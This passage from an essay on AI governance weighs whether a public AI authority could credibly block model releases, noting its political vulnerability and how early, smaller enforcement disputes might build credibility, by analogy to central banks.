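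A public authority would have some advantages over either arrangement. Employees couldn't make it reverse a decision by threatening to join another company, because its rules would apply there too. But it would face pressure from politicians. The president has dismissed members of the Federal Trade Commission and, in June 2025, Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A new AI authority would lack the Federal Reserve's history and its supporters in finance. The large majority of Americans who tell pollsters they want AI regulated would be its natural defenders, but unlike the companies, they are not organised.

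The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve have raised interest rates many times against the wishes of politicians, and each time they kept their powers, people had more reason to expect they would keep them again. An AI authority would have no such history when it first blocked a valuable model. It could start with smaller decisions, such as delaying a minor release or fining a company for withholding test results. If it won those disputes, developers would learn something about whether it could win a larger one. They would learn less if it never had to act, because that could mean that companies complied for fear of a block or that the authority avoided disputes it expected to lose.
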